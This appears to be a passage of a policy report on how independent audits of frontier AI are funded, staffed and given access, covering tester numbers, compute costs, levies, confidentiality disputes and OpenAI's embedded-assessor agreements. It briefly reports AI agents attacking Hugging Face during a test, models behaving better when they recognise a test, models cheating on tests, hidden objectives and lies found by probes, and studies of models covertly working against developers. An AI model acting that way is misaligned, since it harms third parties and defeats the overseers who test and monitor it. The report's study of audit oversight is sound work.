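Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues assume two firms with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

They treat any score above 1,000 as high. By their figures, American nuclear power scores 1,500, air transport 1,030 and medical equipment 191. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is about 5.3 for advanced AI.

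Counting six firms is enough to produce the "high" rating, because six firms score at least 1,667 however they divide the market. Ten equal firms would score 1,000, and fifteen would score 667, which Stein and colleagues would call medium. A legislature could easily reach fifteen if it defined frontier developers broadly enough to include the main Chinese companies and the developers a year behind the leaders. That definition would therefore largely determine whether a state body could test every developer.

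A government may still do the testing itself in an industry with a low concentration score. Medical equipment is one of the least concentrated industries in the comparison, yet the FDA examines devices itself, because it employs enough people to do so. Stein and colleagues think that who audits an industry depends more on its danger and uncertainty than on its concentration. The index also counts companies, but a tester's workload depends on how many models they make and how hard each one is to test.

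### How many testers?

To estimate how many people a state tester would need, Stein and colleagues took American agencies that audit other industries and divided each agency's auditing staff by the revenue of the industry it audits. They then multiplied the result by the revenue of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The last column below shows the same calculation for an industry with four times that revenue.

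| | Auditing staff | Industry revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.54 | 164 | 654 |

For a $25 billion industry, Stein and colleagues estimate roughly 1,250 to 2,000 staff on the nuclear ratio, 600 to 900 on the aviation ratio and 100 to 200 on the medical one. They conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains risky and concentrated.

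The nuclear row deserves little weight. Its own inputs, 36 staff and $0.36 billion, give 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.67, and would raise the estimate for AI to 2,500 staff. More seriously, $0.36 billion is what suppliers earn by selling cybersecurity to nuclear plants, a small fraction of what the plants earn from electricity. For aviation and medical devices, Stein and colleagues used the revenue of the industry that makes the product. Without the nuclear row, the estimates run from about 160 to 720. These are rough too, because when an agency did not publish how many people did the auditing, the researchers often divided an office's staff equally among its duties.

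The last column shows the problem with using revenue to estimate how much testing work there is. If the AI industry's revenue quadruples, so does the estimated number of testers needed, even if the same six developers release the same number of models. A developer that sells one model to twice as many customers doubles its revenue without giving a tester much more to do before release. Some models that need testing earn almost nothing. Anyone can download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for free, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while taking a test rather than serving customers. Revenue is somewhat related to the work that follows a release, since a model with more users will produce more incidents to investigate. Stein and colleagues concede in a footnote that the size of the industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits.

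For their other estimate, they sent specialists a list of audit tasks and asked how many people each task would need for one new model or major update. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits replied. The figures below are for audits one to three years after early 2024 and assume that the risks are high.

| Task, for one model | People and time |
|---|---|
| Automated and hand-written benchmark tests | 3 to 8 people for a week |
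| Attempts by weapons specialists to get dangerous help from the model | 10 to 100 people for a month |
| Tests that give the model tools or draw out harmful tendencies | 10 to 100 people for a month |
| Studies of how people behave when they use the model | 10 to 100 people for a month |
| Studies of wider effects on society | 10 to 100 people for a month |
| Documentation, judging the evidence and managing the project | 6 to 27 people for a month |

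These add up to between 47 and 429 months of one person's work, or about 4 to 36 years. This range is somewhat too wide because it adds all the low figures together and all the high ones. If six developers each released four major models or updates a year, testing them all would take about 90 to 860 people. Benchmarks account for less than 2% of the total, so leaving all of them to a private market would hardly reduce the staff a government needs.

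Both estimates are in the hundreds, but this is partly luck, since the revenue-based estimate would have been quite different in a year when the industry earned more. The task-based estimate is the better guide because it changes with the work, but it is still a guess by eleven people about methods that were barely two years old.

Counting four releases a year may also understate how much testing is needed. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want automated monitoring of the live service, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance.

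The amount of work also depends on how sure the public wants to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second level for the leading developers in the near term. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

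### What governments and donors spend

The Associated Press reports that CAISI has $10 million a year. That could pay about 55 deep-learning engineers at $182,000 each, the upper market salary that Stein and colleagues list, with nothing left for managers, offices or computing. The task-based estimate starts at about 90 testers, so CAISI would fall well short of it, even though it is in the country with most of the leading developers.

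The British institute's budget is about eight times as large, or roughly $80 million. By the same arithmetic, it could pay about 440 engineers, compared with the 30 or so technical researchers it had in May 2024.

The European Commission has to enforce the rules as well as run tests, so it needs both lawyers and engineers. To enforce an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, against large online platforms, it advertised 50 posts, with 10 for assistants and 40 for a mix of legal officers, data scientists, technologists and policy staff. A group of that size could supervise auditors and question developers, but it could not carry out the months of testing in the table above on two dozen models a year.

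Some nonprofits now have more money than CAISI, the American government's testing center. METR raised $71 million in six months, about seven times what CAISI receives in a year. Donors may have meant the money to last for several years, but the comparison still undermines the assumption, common in 2023, that a government tester would be better funded than private ones.

### What the computing costs

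Testers pay for computing as well as people, and how much they pay depends mostly on the test they design. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines whether methods for making a model improve itself really work, gives an unusually full account of its costs. Each of its three main audits asked four versions of the model 1,163 problems, 128 times each, producing about 600,000 answers. The three audits cost $1,465 in total, or about 60 cents per million output tokens. A tester can estimate the cost in advance by multiplying the number of questions, repetitions, versions and tokens per answer by the price per token.

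By the same multiplication, the polling-place test would use a million tokens, with 1,000 requests asked five times each and answers of 200 tokens. The ten attempts in the British cyberattack test of Mythos Preview could use up to a billion. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the polling-place test would cost $10 and the cyberattack test up to $10,000.

More realistic tests also cost more, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real customers. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes automated audits in which one AI model plays the auditor and questions another. A basic audit cost between $0.80 and $1.50. An audit that used extra computing to look more like ordinary use cost $19 to $34, more than 20 times as much. The experiments with one such method cost about $160,000, more than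 a third of which was spent on judging how realistic the audits were.

These costs can strain a university group's budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, costs thousands of dollars on some models because they are larger and write out longer chains of reasoning. A researcher comparing a dozen models on several benchmarks soon faces a prohibitive bill. The paper attributes the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis partly to these costs.

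For a government, people cost much more than computing. At a salary of $182,000 a year, the 3,600 hours of skilled work needed to prepare a set of 30 long METR-style tasks would cost roughly $330,000 before anyone had tested a model. The investigation at OpenAI, which had $400,000 of free credits, was an exception. When a tester depends on the company for computing, the scale of its inquiry also depends on the company.

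### Does an auditor need more computing power?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far extra resources improve an audit. Their auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one auditing job. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many of the model's answers it received, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They use "compute" to mean the probe's number of parameters, and they did not measure dollars or hours of computer time.

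| Auditing job | Effect of a bigger probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a simple classifier treats two groups | Cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10 | More answers and a bigger probe |
| Detecting when a developer passes off the response to one input as the response to another | Rarely helped, beyond the very smallest probes | Seeing inside the model |
| Detecting lies by four open language models | A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 to the score | Seeing one hidden layer |

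The fairness result makes sense because the gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and averages become more precise with more answers. A larger budget therefore improves this kind of audit. But a probe that saw only the classifier's final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting substituted responses, however large the probe was and however many answers it received.

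In the lie-detection test, Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how reliably it ranked a lie above an honest reply, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Without access to the model's internals, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90. A probe with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts reached 0.92. So money can make up for most of the access a developer refuses in this test, but it can't make up for any of it when the auditor sees only yes-or-no answers and has to detect substituted ones.

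A government cannot use these results to decide how much computing to buy for tests of dangerous abilities. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, while the language models had up to 72 billion, so the probes needed little computing. The probes were also tested only on lies that the researchers knew about. Even with the most data and the fullest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the probes had not seen in training, and a larger probe recovered only about 0.03. The study is more useful for setting audit fees, since it shows that the right mix of access, data and computing differs between kinds of audit.

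### Four ways to pay

Employing 90 to 860 testers at $182,000 each would cost $17 million to $156 million a year. Doubling those sums to cover computing, managers and offices gives $34 million to $312 million, or about 0.1% to 1.3% of the $25 billion that the American industry earned in 2024. The companies could easily pay this, so the argument is mostly about whose interests the testers will serve when they are paid.

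| | Who bears the cost | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer, and its customers if it raises prices | Auditors try to keep clients, and developers look for the cheapest audit that will pass |
| Levy into a common pool | Every developer the law covers, by a formula | Auditors try to satisfy whoever assigns the work, and developers lobby over the formula and the budget |
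| Taxes | All taxpayers, including people who never use AI | Testers try to satisfy ministers and legislators, and each government hopes another will pay |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Testers study the dangers that donors worry about |

There is good evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors, especially from the trial with Gujarat's factories. But developer fees have the advantage of growing with the amount of work, and no legislature has to vote for the money. They suit the 1,000 websites in the polling example better than the six developers, because an auditor with many small clients depends less on each one.

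A voluntary fee also puts developers that pay for a thorough audit at a disadvantage. Their costs are higher than those of rivals that don't pay, so they must either earn less or charge more. If every developer has to pay, they can all pass some of the cost on to customers, and none gains by skipping the audit.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a compulsory levy for this reason among others. It argues that AI companies should pay for verification because they create the risks and take the profits. The companies would not choose the evaluator or influence the result. The paper draws on two American arrangements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed companies, is funded by fees from those companies and from brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission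 approves its budget. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug makers pay the FDA fees towards the cost of reviewing their products.

The way the bill is divided also creates incentives. Suppose the pool needs $100 million a year from six developers with the market shares that Stein and colleagues assume. A levy proportional to revenue would charge the two largest $25 million each and the other four $12.5 million each. Equal shares would charge everyone about $16.7 million, which is harder on the smaller companies and would discourage newcomers. Under either formula, a developer with eight risky releases a year would pay the same as one of equal size with a single release, even though its models need more testing.

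The same paper suggests fees based on the expected workload. The fund would set fee bands in advance according to the family of models, any material changes, the access the evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. Setting them in advance matters because a developer that paid by the hour would want the auditor to ask fewer questions. But the developer would then have a reason to describe a new version as a minor change to get into a cheaper band. The fund would need its own engineers to check this, and it could use findings like those of Goyal and colleagues to decide which kinds of audit need many answers from the model and which need access to its internals.

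Developers keep some influence under a levy. Six companies that fund all the testing will lobby the body that approves the budget, and they may well agree among themselves that it is too high. With only six payers, the contributions also have to be compulsory, because one large company that stopped paying would cut the funding by a quarter.

Taxes are the natural way to pay for tests that use classified information, but legislators have many other uses for the money and voters rarely notice a disaster that testing prevented. Hadfield and Clark add a reason to expect governments as a group to spend too little. If Britain tests a model thoroughly, other countries benefit without paying, so each has some reason to wait for another to test. A fixed budget like CAISI's also does not grow when developers release more models.

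Philanthropists have paid for much of the outside testing so far because they can fund it without legislation. They can support work that neither a developer nor a ministry would commission, such as testing whether a chatbot gives Somali speakers the right polling place. But donors can change their minds, so a country that requires audits by law cannot rely on gifts to pay for them.

Stein and colleagues recommend funding both government institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. The most sensible division is probably for a levy to fund routine testing of frontier models and for taxes to fund secret work and research into new tests, leaving donors free to support whatever the others neglect. Brundage and colleagues say it is urgent to explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. American legislators have hardly begun to do so, since the laws in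 California and Illinois and the federal draft all let developers hire their own auditors.

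## What must stay confidential, and who can be trusted with it?

Even a well-funded tester can fail if the developer does not give it enough access. Developers who refuse access usually cite confidentiality, and sometimes they are right. To judge a refusal, it helps to know what kind of secret is involved and who would be harmed by a leak.

### Five kinds of secret

| Secret | Who would suffer from a leak? | Which testers can lawfully hold it? |
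|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | The developer, and the public if criminals run the model without its safeguards | Any tester the developer admits, and a state body with the power to demand access |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Mainly the developer | Any tester that signs a confidentiality agreement, and officials whom the law binds to silence |
| Hazardous test results | The public | Generally any tester, unless the results draw on classified material |
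| Held-out test questions | Everyone who relies on the scores | Any tester, as long as the developer does not see them |
| Classified information about threats | The state, its informants and the public | Only people with security clearances, in government or at its contractors |

A leak of the weights would be the hardest to repair, because nobody can recall a copy. Testers hardly ever need a copy, since the developer's computers can run calculations on the weights and send back the results. Even without a copy, testers can lose access because of their nationality. The export-control directive of June 2026 cut off all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, so an outside team with foreign members could have suddenly lost its access.

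Trade secrets include how a developer trained a model, what data it bought and which experiments failed. Rivals would gain most from a leak. A developer can share these secrets with anyone under a contract, and the usual penalty for breaking it is a lawsuit. Officials face stricter rules, and in the United States a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime.

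Hazardous results differ because both the developer and the public may benefit from keeping them secret. Suppose a biologist finds twenty prompts that make a model explain a difficult step in growing a pathogen. Readers need to know that the model gave real help, but they don't need the prompts, which would help an attacker. The law mostly lets the tester decide whether to publish them. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who works them out, but it has no comparable rule for biology.

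Test questions are unusual because the tester has to keep them from the developer, whose next model could otherwise learn the answers. But a tester who sends the questions through the developer's service reveals them to the developer and has to rely on a promise to delete them.

One document can contain several of these secrets. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), a person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A description of the rewards used in training could help a competitor, but it could also explain why a model cheats on its tests.

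### Depth against openness

Testers with more access to confidential information can usually publish less of their work. Officials with security clearances can combine knowledge of a model's internals with intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon, but they have to leave most of their reasoning out of any public report. University researchers can publish every prompt and answer, as the Stanford group did with HELM, because they mostly see what a customer sees. Private auditors and embedded assessors fall between these two groups, under contracts that vary by company.

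Testers can publish a finding and hold back the details that would help an attacker. The British institute published how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack and what the simulation left out. The American center's decision to publish nothing on leading models after the summer of 2026 therefore went further than was needed to protect such details.

Withholding evidence still has a drawback, because readers who can't check it have to rely mostly on the tester's independence. Who collected the evidence matters much less when readers can check it themselves. After Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of the company, readers had to decide how far they trusted METR.

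Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access and a large group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. A country could reasonably want both. The outside auditors could examine what any user can see and argue about it in public, while the embedded evaluators examine what outsiders cannot reach. It is harder to decide how much inside access a good audit needs, since each additional person with access could leak confidential information.

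### Are a model's answers enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A black-box tester looks for failures by trying inputs, and there are too many to try them all. A tester with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and use this to search for attacks instead of guessing. The tester can also train the model a little further to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse.

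A model's answers alone also give little idea of why it fails. Someone who counts a chatbot's invented polling places cannot tell whether it learned from outdated listings or from human raters who preferred a confident answer to "I don't know". Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to see the model's weights and also records, including information about the training data and the developer's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look. They thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risk small.

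There is some experimental evidence that auditors find more when they have access to a model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with this access uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. A game is only a rough guide to an audit, though, because its players know there is something to find.

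Their own experiments suggest that partial access can provide much of the benefit of full access. In the lie-detection test, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score of their small neural networks by 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. If this holds more widely, a developer could share only a small part of a model's internals and still give the auditor most of the benefit.

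But the amount of access needed varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08, so if a regulator based its rule on Gemma, Mistral's auditors would get too little access. More access could also lower the score. On one kind of lie that was not in their training data, the networks did best with only word probabilities and somewhat worse when they were also given hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the networks to learn the peculiarities of the lies they had trained on.

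Deep access mattered most when the developer might be cheating by swapping one response for another. A developer can easily alter a final answer, but faking many layers of calculations that fit the answer would be much harder. This is probably the best argument against black-box audits, because it doesn't depend on the auditor being especially clever.

Even black-box access can leak confidential information. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary access through a company's service to infer features of a model, extract its training data and train copies on its answers. Developers' caution about testers is therefore at least partly justified, though they already accept the same risk from paying customers.

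### Structured access

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, an option between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets outsiders use it remotely, but controls what they can do with it and prevents them from modifying it or working out how it was built. Shevlane was mainly concerned with how companies should release models to users in general.

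In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside researchers. They examined what access different kinds of research require and proposed interfaces that would give approved researchers more access than customers get, such as the ability to train a model further or inspect some of its internals. A researcher studying the polling-place error could then, without receiving the weights, see what probability the model gave each alternative address, or retrain a copy on the developer's computers to see whether the error went away.

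Testing a model through an interface on the developer's computers solves much of the problem of theft, and it would help academics most, since they have the least access now. It does less to establish trust, because the developer can see the test questions and the tester has to believe that the interface is running the right model. The developer can also close the tester's account. A neutral host or a state laboratory could run the interface instead, but the developer would have to agree to send its weights there.

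### What Britain was promised

The first large trial of voluntary access was the Bletchley Park agreement of November 2023 on testing before release. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the tests found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the UK AI Safety Institute access before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so.

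By then the institute had said it had begun testing models before their release. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could have begun with one company's model. The episode is still evidence against relying on promises, because nobody had written down what the companies had to hand over or when, and the institute had no legal power to require it.

Access improved after 2023, when the ARC team never saw the version of GPT-4 that customers got. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the British and American institutes, and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors of its model o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for launch. By 2025, testing a nearly finished model before launch had become fairly normal at OpenAI, though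 still at the company's discretion.

A tester who examines a nearly finished model learns little about what happened while the company was building it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during an internal test, and the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outside investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

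California's law on frontier models, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Without OpenAI's invitation, the public would have had no outside account of what the agents did.

### Who decides what the public reads?

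OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on Hugging Face, and it did so. The investigators said they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. More worryingly, they said they had kept in mind that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. An investigator with that concern can soften a report without any demand from the company.

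In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that in private negotiations, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

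Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

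The companies also worried that an evaluator's staff might pass secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban makes sense for individuals, but extending it to whole organizations would do harm, because there are few capable evaluation groups and comparing developers is one of the most useful things they can do. Having a company observer present would be worse, since employees are unlikely to criticize their managers in front of one.

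Evaluators had set out their own terms on September 18, in a letter that more than 200 people eventually signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) allows redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It also calls for direct communication with company boards, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding when a finding is unflattering.

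Both sides accept that a company may remove trade secrets from a report, but they disagree about who decides what counts as one. Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information could cover nearly the whole report. A list of permitted grounds for redaction is narrower, but it includes "intellectual property", which a company could also interpret broadly. The list would do little good unless someone other than the company settled disputes. The leading companies promised independent evaluation in the White House accord they signed in late September, but the accord does not specify how to conduct it.

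### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also govern what employees may tell evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators, but Jasmine Wang does not.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes the real reason was different. For months he had been warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

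Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers added that he carefully removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once had for her work and that IT staff had never removed, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

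OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. The Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement from the company's research leaders, who said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and declined to go into detail because they generally keep employment matters private. They agreed with the letter that outside assessors should work inside the company. METR declined to comment.

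Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the secrets or the employees concerned, and a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks. But Korbak's job was to give sensitive information to outsiders, and neither he, his former colleagues nor the public knows what OpenAI thinks he did wrong. Careful colleagues will therefore probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what employees may tell evaluators, which would not require discussing the three cases.

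### Four agreements

In September, after Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give them "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI announced the terms it had agreed with four groups.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
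| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful answers | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

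These are gains over earlier arrangements. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI between them, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators. The assessors will see some models that are not on sale. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors can receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

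The access is still well short of an employee's, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls it "not comparable". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for further access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

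Apollo has to work with a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the same reporters that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. After the October dismissals, an employee with an awkward observation may well say nothing if the company will hear about the conversation first.

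Apollo Research can report what it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that her team skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that the company declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in his newsletter, thezvi, along with a useful rule that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

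Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious because a company can run a model for months before selling it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm during that time.

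OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Korbak was unconvinced, and called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

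OpenAI has some reason to begin with narrow projects, because hosting several groups for weeks or months is a much larger undertaking than the six days the Hugging Face investigators spent there. Mowshowitz thinks the terms break Altman's promise, but he still welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A licensed auditor would check this, and the Illinois law will require such a check every year from 2028.

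Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It writes mainly for the OpenAI researchers whose models it will help improve, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire apparently declined, but a possible acquisition target is an odd choice of independent assessor.

Transluce's agreement does include one good safeguard on redaction. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee is somewhat independent of the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it still belongs to the organization under review. A government body bound to confidentiality could also receive the unredacted report, as state officials in Illinois will be able to with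 auditors' reports. It could then check whether each deletion protects a trade secret, which readers of the public version cannot do.

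## How do other high-risk industries divide the work?

Nuclear plants, aircraft makers and radio equipment makers also have secrets to protect, and outsiders inspect them anyway. Government staff do most of the inspecting in some of these industries, and in others the government leaves it to private firms. In October 2024, Stein and colleagues published a comparison of nine such arrangements to see what the industries in each group have in common and where advanced AI would fit.

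### Nine regimes and seven factors

Stein and colleagues started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure. They kept those where companies innovate especially fast, judging by patents, and chose typical products or security systems within them. Eight of the nine regimes are American. For the ninth, they used the European Union's oversight of large online platforms because the United States has less of it.

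For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also scored seven features of the industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Four of these make up what they call criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm third parties could suffer, how much it costs to check that a company follows the rules, and how sensitive the auditor's information is. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are and how much attention the public pays.

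The table orders the regimes by how large a role the regulator plays. The criticality column averages only the four criticality ratings.

| Regime | Average of all seven factors | Criticality alone | Steps in which the regulator takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 2.5 | All three |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.43 | 2.5 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 2.25 | All three |
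| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | 1.75 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | 1.86 | 1.75 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | 2.0 | Development only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 1.75 | Development only |
| Accounts of listed companies | 1.43 | 1.5 | Development only |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | 1.5 | Development only |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | 1.5 to 3.0 | Not settled |

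The regulator takes part in all three steps in the four regimes with the highest averages, and in fewer steps in the others. (The nuclear average should be 2.57, which is still the highest, because Stein and colleagues left one of the seven ratings out of the sum.) Criticality alone matches the regulator's role less closely in the middle of the table. For example, radio devices have the same criticality score as defense contractors and online platforms, where regulators do much more. The scores separate the top three regimes from the rest fairly well but are a poor guide to the order of the others.

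Advanced AI could rank almost anywhere in the table. Experts disagree about how much harm it could do to third parties, for example, so Stein and colleagues rate that factor as either low or high. At the bottom of its range, AI falls between credit ratings and defense contractors, and at the top it exceeds nuclear plants. On criticality alone the range is wider, from level with company accounts to above everything else in the table. A government therefore has to judge how dangerous AI is on other grounds, and can then look at how other industries handle similar risks.

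### Nuclear plants and radio devices

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is, then who has the staff, expertise and access to do it or could efficiently acquire them, and finally which kind of auditor fits both answers. The options are public bodies, private auditors appointed by a public body, private auditors chosen by the company, and the company's own staff.

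Nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices lead to opposite choices about who should do the testing. Stein and colleagues could not measure most of the seven factors directly, so they used a stand-in measure for each.

| Factor | Stand-in | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about risk | Length of technical standards, and the share still unfinished | Medium | Low |
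| Harm to third parties | Most relevant event in Britain's National Risk Register | High (a nuclear accident, "catastrophic") | Low (no event listed) |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rule that applies | High | High |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | High (1,500) | Low (557) |
| Rarity of skills | Salary in a comparable job | Medium ($122,000) | Low ($108,000) |
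| Public attention | Google News results, 2019 to 2024 | High (43 million) | Low (40,000) |

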